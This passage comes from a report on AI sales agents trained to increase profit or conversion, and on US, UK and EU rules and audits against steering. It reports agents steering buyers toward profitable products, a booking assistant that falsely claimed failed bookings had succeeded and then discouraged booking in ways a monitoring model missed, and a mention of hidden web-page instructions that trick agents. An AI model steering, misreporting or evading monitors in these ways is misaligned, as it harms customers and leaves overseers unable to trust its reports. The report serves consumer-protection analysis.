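Training Qwen on profit more than doubled its earnings, although it sold slightly less. GPT-5.4 sold the most products but did not earn the most profit, a pattern that also appeared with the two loans. These figures exclude negotiations in which the seller broke a rule. Qwen did so 43 percent of the time before training and 1 percent afterwards.

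One negotiation in the paper resembles steering. Three buyers opened with offers for the cheapest of three video recorders, which was listed at $55.99 and had cost the seller $42.07. The trained seller turned down the first buyer's $40 and proposed the two more expensive recorders. The buyer paid $140 for one of them, which had cost the seller $55.99.

In the simulation, that recorder was worth $147.60 to the buyer, who therefore gained $7.60. The buyer could have gained at most $3.59 from the cheapest recorder, which was worth $45.66 to them and which the seller could not sell for less than $42.07. After training, products also went more often to the buyer who valued them most, in 69 percent of sales compared with 54 percent before.

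Training on profit can therefore improve the match between customers and products, as Inderst and Ottaviani argue commissions sometimes do. But the buyers in Liu and colleagues' study knew exactly what each product was worth to them, so bad recommendations had little influence on them. Steering works on customers who lack such knowledge, such as a borrower who cannot tell whether a lower rate was available. Liu and colleagues did not measure the seller's honesty or how much buyers gained overall.

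### Sales training in commercial use

None of the lenders with AI agents has reported training them on sales, but other companies have published results from similar training. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text. Meta took past ads that differed only in wording and trained the model to write more like the versions that drew more clicks. Meta used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal.

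In a ten-week trial in 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, those who used this model had a click-through rate of about 3.3 percent, compared with about 3.1 percent for those who used a model trained only to imitate good ads, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. The advertiser sees each suggestion and decides whether to run it, a check that a live conversation does not have. Jiang and colleagues report no measure of accuracy in their main results. They suggest the same method could train customer support agents on measures such as the share of problems resolved.

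Other systems learn from sales, but people still talk to the customers. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system at a Chinese carmaker that decides which potential customers sales staff should contact first. In a 160-day trial, it raised conversions by 4.7 percent in one province and 8.7 percent in another. Its score rewards fast sales, with nearly full credit for a customer who commits on the first day and none for one who takes 30 days. If people who compare several offers take longer to decide, the system would rank them lower. *SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor, 2025) reports 43.2 percent more conversions when salespeople used a program that estimated the chance of a sale as they talked. The figure comes from the company that makes the program, and the program was trained on conversations written by GPT-4o.

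*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a website sales agent that does talk to customers. It was built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4.6 million real commercial conversations. Part of its training used 190,000 pairs of replies from similar points in a conversation. In each pair, one reply had come before progress, such as a booking or a stated wish to buy, and the other before the customer stalled or left. Training favoured the first reply, which is close to training on conversion.

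From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned visitors to Javo, to an agent based on GPT-5.2, or to no AI agent. The two agents had the same interface and tools. Among visitors who wrote to an agent, conversion was 21.6 percent higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. On 20 sites with human chat staff, Javo's conversion rate was about the same as the staff's, 11.26 percent against 11.20 percent. Each conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with staff.

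Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody outside the company has reviewed the statistics. Javo earned the sites 10.0 percent more per visitor than no agent and 16.9 percent more than the GPT-5.2 agent. Together, these results imply that adding the GPT-5.2 agent cut revenue by about 6 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that only 8 percent of visitors ever wrote to it.

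### Selling more without more false claims

Javo made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.2 despite selling more. Auditors who did not know which agent had written each reply found them in 0.15 percent of Javo's replies and 0.56 percent of GPT-5.2's. Customers returned 4.0 percent of orders with Javo and 4.1 percent when the same sites offered no agent, so there was no sign that more customers regretted buying with Javo.

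The likely reason is that Tannenbaum also added 34,000 examples that taught the model to offer no discounts outside the site's policy, to make no claims missing from the catalogue, and to pass customers to a person on request. A version without these examples scored 7.13 out of 10 on a test of selling, barely above the full version's 7.01. But on a test of following a shop's rules, it scored 58 percent, compared with 73 percent for the full version and 65 percent for the original model. By these figures, training on sales alone made the model worse at following rules, and the added examples prevented this while barely lowering its selling score.

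The trial did not measure whether Javo steered people to products with higher margins. An agent can do that while making only accurate claims, by describing the more profitable product at length and the other one briefly, as the book chatbots did. Javo also gave no product recommendations on the three financial advice sites, so the trial provides little evidence about loans. A low return rate is also less reassuring for a mortgage, because most borrowers cannot cancel one after a few weeks.

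Williams and colleagues also tried having a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, but this worked less well. The booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder for the second model to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples also did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data, and it made the model look safer on standard tests than it was.

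A company could also change the score itself by subtracting some part of the customer's loss. Suppose loan B costs the borrower $4,000 more than loan A, and the score counts each dollar of that loss as w dollars, as in the decision rule from the first section. Loan B's average score is then

**0.26 × ($5,000 − w × $4,000)**

Loan A still scores $900, so training would favour it once w was above about 0.38. The same method can reward advice not to borrow. If a borrower would lose $6,000 by taking loan A and $10,000 by taking loan B, both loans score below zero once w is above 0.5, so "do not borrow" becomes the best reply.

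Measuring the loss is the hard part. A lender can often calculate it for a refinancing, but for a first mortgage the lender would need to know what other lenders would have offered. It would also have to accept lower revenue, because at any w above 0.38 the agent would give up the $400 per conversation that loan B adds.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on commissions or revenue and then measured whether it steered customers to worse products. El and Zou measured false claims but offered no choice of product. Liu and colleagues trained a model to prefer profitable products but did not measure harm to buyers.

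Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model on simulated borrowers whose best option is known. For some borrowers, that would be not to borrow. They would reward one copy for conversion, another for revenue with equal margins on every loan, and the third for revenue with higher margins on some loans, chosen at random so that margin was unrelated to quality. They would then compare what each copy recommended to new borrowers, with no sales instruction in the prompt. If only the third copy favoured the high-margin loans, the cause would be the difference in margins. If all three recommended borrowing too often, the cause would more likely be that each copy had scored zero in training when it advised against borrowing.

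The test should also change the margins after training. A human broker who learns that loan B no longer pays more has no reason to keep pushing it, but a model that had learned to recommend loan B might continue until the company retrained it, even if nobody still gained.

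## Which rules bind AI sales agents, and which old remedies carry over

As of December 2026, Britain, the European Union and the United States appear to have no law written specifically for AI sales agents. General consumer law covers them, because it governs how a company treats its customers whatever tools the company uses.

### Consumer law in Britain, the US and the EU

On March 9, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. According to this guidance, a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The CMA expects businesses to test their agents, have people regularly review the agents' conversations,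 and correct faults quickly. A service that uses an agent to compare deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers.

*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, warns that companies may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less, especially where agents optimise for conversion. The CMA considers it "likely to be unlawful" for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. This view covers more than false statements, but it is a regulator's interpretation of existing law, and no court appears to have applied it to an AI agent.

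In the US, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company risks a case like the one LendEDU faced if its agent calls its advice impartial when payments shape it. But Genasci Smith, Wu and King point out in *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a Stanford policy brief, that the FTC's AI cases have targeted exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer, and not conflicts of interest. They think the FTC could treat it as unfair for an agent to favour its owner's products in a way that causes harm, even if the agent says nothing false. The FTC has not said when it would do so.

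According to the Congressional Research Service, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor (2025), US lending laws apply whether a lender uses pencil and paper or AI. Some states have added their own rules. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 lets licensing agencies, including the Texas Department of Savings and Mortgage Lending, impose sanctions, according to that department's *AI and Blockchain in the Mortgage Industry* (2025). In May 2026, Colorado instead replaced its broad AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with narrower transparency duties.

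An EU directive already bans misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. On November 11, 2026 the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed a regulation to replace it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would prohibit every trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches. The regulation would also ban harmful personalised prices, but only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. That ban would seldom apply to a seller whose agent charged more to people who seemed unlikely to bargain.

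According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the proposal also deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well in that area. The European Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so they are unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

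These laws are easier to apply to a false claim than to accurate advice that leaves out the better product. US mortgage law is more specific because it regulates pay directly.

### Who holds the licence when software sells a mortgage

The US SAFE Act of 2008 requires mortgage loan originators to register or hold a licence. Federal regulations (eCFR) define an originator for this purpose as "an individual who" takes a loan application and offers or negotiates terms for gain. Licence applicants must give fingerprints and take an exam, which a program cannot do.

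People in the industry draw opposite conclusions from this. Chrisman Commentary's *How Does Agentic AI in Mortgage Origination Meet Safe Act Standards?* (2026) argues that a bot that discusses loan terms or takes applications is doing unlicensed work, and that lenders should not mistake regulators' inaction for consent. Shetty, in *The SAFE Act Line for AI Mortgage Assistants*, argues that software needs no licence because it is not an individual, but that a licensed loan officer must supervise each conversation and take responsibility for it. The officer would not have to be present and could approve in advance which terms the agent may quote to which borrowers. Shetty runs a company that sells such agents and would benefit from this reading, but concedes that there is no definitive federal answer.

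On either view, lenders still need human loan officers. *Is AI Ready to Arrange Your Mortgage Without a Human Loan Officer?* (Lazerson, 2026) says the same. But their supervision could be thin. According to Shetty, by mid-2026 no state had limited how many AI conversations one officer may oversee.

### Whether the mortgage pay rule reaches software

The rule against pay tied to loan terms defines "originator" more broadly. Its definition covers a "person", which can mean a company, and includes a lender's contractors (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The company that supplies the software might therefore be an originator, though the software itself cannot be.

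Under the CFPB's commentary, presenting a consumer with loan terms selected to fit their finances counts as the work of a loan originator. An AI supplier whose agent does this for a fee arguably meets the definition. But the text does not settle the point, and the supplier could reply that it only provides a tool and that the lender deals with the borrower, just as a company that builds online forms does not take loan applications.

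If the supplier is an originator, its fee for each completed loan counts as compensation, which the rule defines to include "any financial or similar incentive". The fee would still be legal if it were the same for every loan, but not if it rose with the interest rate or gave the supplier a share of the lender's profit on each loan.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent trained on the lender's margin, because nobody receives a training score as pay. The rule also doesn't cover the margin of a lender that funds its own loans, and its steering ban applies only when an originator would earn more. A lender could therefore apparently train its agent to recommend whichever loan earned the lender most, although it could not pay a loan officer a bonus for making the same recommendations.

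The table applies the rule's text to five arrangements. The results are interpretations, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on any of them for AI.

| Arrangement | Likely result under the pay rule |
|---|---|
| A lender trains its own agent on margin | Not covered, because no originator earns more |
| A brokerage trains its agent to favour lenders that pay it more | The steering ban applies, because the brokerage is an originator, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest |
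| A supplier gets the same fee for every completed loan | Allowed, whether or not the supplier is an originator |
| A supplier gets a larger fee when the interest rate is higher | Forbidden if the supplier is an originator, otherwise not covered |
| The loan officer who supervises the agent earns more on higher-rate loans | Forbidden |

Shetty reads the rule similarly, as binding the supervising officer and the institution that pays the officer, but not the AI agent, which receives no pay. A lender that trained its agent to increase its margin could still break other laws, for example if the agent misled borrowers or charged one racial group more than another.

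### Rewarding every product equally

To extend the ban on varying pay to software, a regulator would have to bar the training score, the product ranking and the supplier's fee from depending on what each product earns. It would also need a proxy test like the CFPB's, because a score that rewarded loans with low first payments, for instance, could favour the most profitable loans without measuring profit. The requirement would have to cover testing as well, because a lender could train two agents on conversion alone and then keep the one that happened to bring in more revenue.

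Equal rewards would not protect a customer who should not buy, and the lender could still write a sales instruction in the system prompt. In the earlier example of two loans, a lender that switched its training score from revenue to conversion would give up $400 per conversation. It might recover some of that by charging more for every loan, which would hurt borrowers who already shopped around and help those who had trusted the agent.

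### Showing the cheapest suitable option

Ordinary code could find the three loans that the mortgage rule's safe harbour requires, including the one with the lowest rate, and show them on screen before the language model recommended anything, so that the model couldn't leave them out. An agent that phones people would have to send the list by text or email, since few borrowers can compare three loans by ear.

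This would cost little to run. Sellers would lose the extra revenue from customers who never ask for a cheaper option, and they might respond by moving part of the price into charges that the comparison leaves out.

A lender's own agent could list only the lender's loans, as with the neutral tables that customers can request. It could also show customers the cheapest loan and then talk them out of it, using caveats like those the book chatbots attached to unsponsored titles.

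### A duty to act for the customer

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, starting with fields such as finance and health care. The software itself cannot bear the duty because it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and could not steer users to their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They would also need consent before using people's data for anything beyond the task or letting the agent take certain high-stakes actions.

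Senator Mark Warner introduced a US Senate bill with similar aims, the AI AGENT Act, in July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents acting for users would have to avoid self-dealing and keep real-time records that others could audit, and users could not waive these protections. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) describes an FTC registry that could quickly remove products that abuse users' trust. The bill was before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

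Both proposals centre on agents that act on a user's behalf. A lender's sales agent works for the lender, so it would probably fall outside them, except perhaps where it also acts for the borrower. Requiring full loyalty to customers from sellers' agents would be odd, because a shop's assistant would have to send customers to a cheaper rival. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* suggests that general assistants stay neutral while merchants use their own agents, which disclose their commercial role and have access to verified facts. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of car dealers, whom no reasonable buyer would expect to be selfless. Separating the roles protects customers only if they treat the merchant's agent as a salesperson, and a clear warning did not stop most readers in the book experiment from choosing a sponsored title.

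A duty of loyalty is also hard to enforce. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC because customers cannot see a breach and usually lose too little individually to sue.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. Britain's commission ban had a similar effect on human advisers, and many small savers went without advice. Fewer might go without if software provided it. The maker of the sales agent Javo puts the cost of a conversation at 6 cents, and a fee to cover honest advice would deter few people if the advice cost about that much. But liability for bad advice could cost far more than the conversation.

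### Telling customers about the conflict

An AI agent can disclose any payment with each recommendation it makes. The company should add the notice with ordinary code, because language models often failed to mention the sponsorship in the flight test. Disclosure costs sellers little, but it may lead buyers to turn down good offers, as people did when the FTC showed them brokers' premiums.

Genasci Smith and colleagues object that disclosure works only if the customer has the time and skill to evaluate it and somewhere else to go. Someone who delegates a purchase may never see the options that the agent rejected. If the agent was trained to increase revenue, there may also be no sponsor to name. A borrower truthfully told that "we trained this assistant to increase our revenue" would still not know which loan to distrust. A more useful notice would give the price of the cheapest comparable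 option.

### Audits with test customers

To study life insurance sales in India, researchers had to train people to pose as customers and send them to agents one by one. With an AI agent, an auditor can run thousands of conversations and change one detail at a time. Under the CFPB's commentary, pay depends on a loan term if a different term would have changed the pay. An auditor can apply the same test to advice by checking whether the agent would have recommended another loan if the lender's margin had been different. This requires a copy of the system in which margins can be changed, and simulated borrowers whose best option is known.

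If 2 percent of customers receive bad advice, a random sample of about 150 conversations has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At Javo's cost per conversation, the sample would cost $9, although checking the advice would cost much more. But a model can learn to mislead one kind of person and not others, as the therapy chatbot did. An auditor who invented only confident, well-informed customers would find nothing, however many conversations they ran.

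Researchers are also trying to test loyalty in general. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* uses 47 scenarios to check whether agents meet duties such as carrying out instructions faithfully and staying within them. A language model grades the results, and the developers caution that pass rates describe agents' behaviour only in these scenarios.

Audits could miss steering that occurs only on real accounts, or in versions released after the test. They also cost honest sellers money, and the expense is hardest on small firms. A regulator could reduce it by testing a supplier's system once for all the lenders that use it, but each lender's prompt and loan prices would still need a separate check.

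### Whether software is easier to police than brokers

A company can keep every word its AI agent writes or speaks, while a broker's conversation with a borrower usually left no record. The CMA recommends strong audit logs, and Shetty says state examiners have begun asking lenders which licensed officer was responsible for each application an agent handled. Correcting an agent once can also change the advice every customer receives, whereas a regulator has to deal with bad brokers one at a time.

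But the transcript is poor evidence of much of this harm, because it records what the agent said, and steering often consists of leaving something out. To judge a recommendation, a regulator would need to know which other loans the borrower could have had that day, what each cost and what each earned the lender. The recommendation may also result from training that happened months earlier. The mortgage pay rule makes lenders and brokers keep records of originators' pay for three years, according to the CFPB's *Loan Originator Compensation Requirements Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2013). The equivalent for software would be a record of the training score, the results of tests between versions, and the supplier's contract.

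Testing is also difficult because suppliers such as Sierra keep adjusting their agents after launch. An agent that passes a test in March may behave differently by June. Regulators could require companies to keep old versions and rerun them when someone complains. Even then, experts can disagree about what a program does, as they did over how much price mattered in Trivago's rankings.

A regulator with full access to the system, the prices and past versions could probably detect steering by software more reliably than steering by brokers. A customer or journalist who can see only the chat window is in a weaker position, and could compare two brokers' quotes for the same loan as easily as they could test the software.

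### Agents that work for the buyer

Buyers could also use their own AI agents. Mortgage borrowers seldom collect more than two quotes, but software could collect ten and spare them the effort and awkwardness of asking. The AI AGENT Act would help by requiring online platforms with at least 50 million US customers to admit outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*.

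An agent that shops for the buyer may still belong to a seller. Amazon's "Buy for Me" buys from other websites for customers, and Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Amazon does not tell users how its agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. Sellers may also market to agents instead of people, or trick agents with instructions hidden in a web page. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase.

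*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which even a perfectly accurate AI assistant can leave some buyers worse off. A shopping platform hosts two of three products, A, B and C, ranked from high to low quality, and earns a commission only on those two. Shoppers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more when they compare products. Without AI, they compare only the two hosted products. An AI assistant uses each shopper's tastes to select the two most suitable products from all three. Sellers take this into account when they set prices.

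The numbers in this example are invented to show how the harm can arise. Suppose a platform sells two products, A and C. A shopper values A at $200 and C at $80. A costs $100 and C costs $50. The quality gap stands out, so the shopper buys A and gains $100. The platform then adds an assistant, and competition cuts the price of A to $95. The assistant shows A alongside B, which the shopper values at $150 and which costs $60. A is still the better choice, because the shopper would gain $105 from A and $90 from B. But A and B are fairly similar in quality, so the price difference now stands out, and the shopper buys B. The shopper ends up $10 worse off than before, even though A became cheaper and the assistant ranked it first.

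Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. Shoppers as a group still gain in such cases, and the harm doesn't come from steering, because the assistant ranks products only by how well they suit the shopper. But the paradox shows a weakness in any rule that requires sellers to display the best option, since the products shown next to it can affect the choice.

An agent that picks the product and leaves the shopper only to approve it avoids the distorted comparison, but sellers adjust their prices to this too. When the platform hosts A and B, such an agent can raise both prices because it gives full weight to quality differences that shoppers had underrated. In some cases, the AI design that earns the platform most leaves both the platform and shoppers as a group worse off than having no AI. The model assumes the AI has exact information about each person's preferences, which no real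 agent has, and nobody has tested the model's predictions on an actual market.

For mortgages, the pay rule would also apply to a buyer's agent. On one reading of the CFPB's commentary, a company that charged borrowers only for independent advice might qualify for an exemption meant for advisers such as accountants and housing counsellors. If its agent also filled in applications for a fee, or if a lender paid it for referrals, the company would probably count as a loan originator. It then could not earn more when a borrower paid a higher rate, but a lender that funds its own loans and uses its own agent could.
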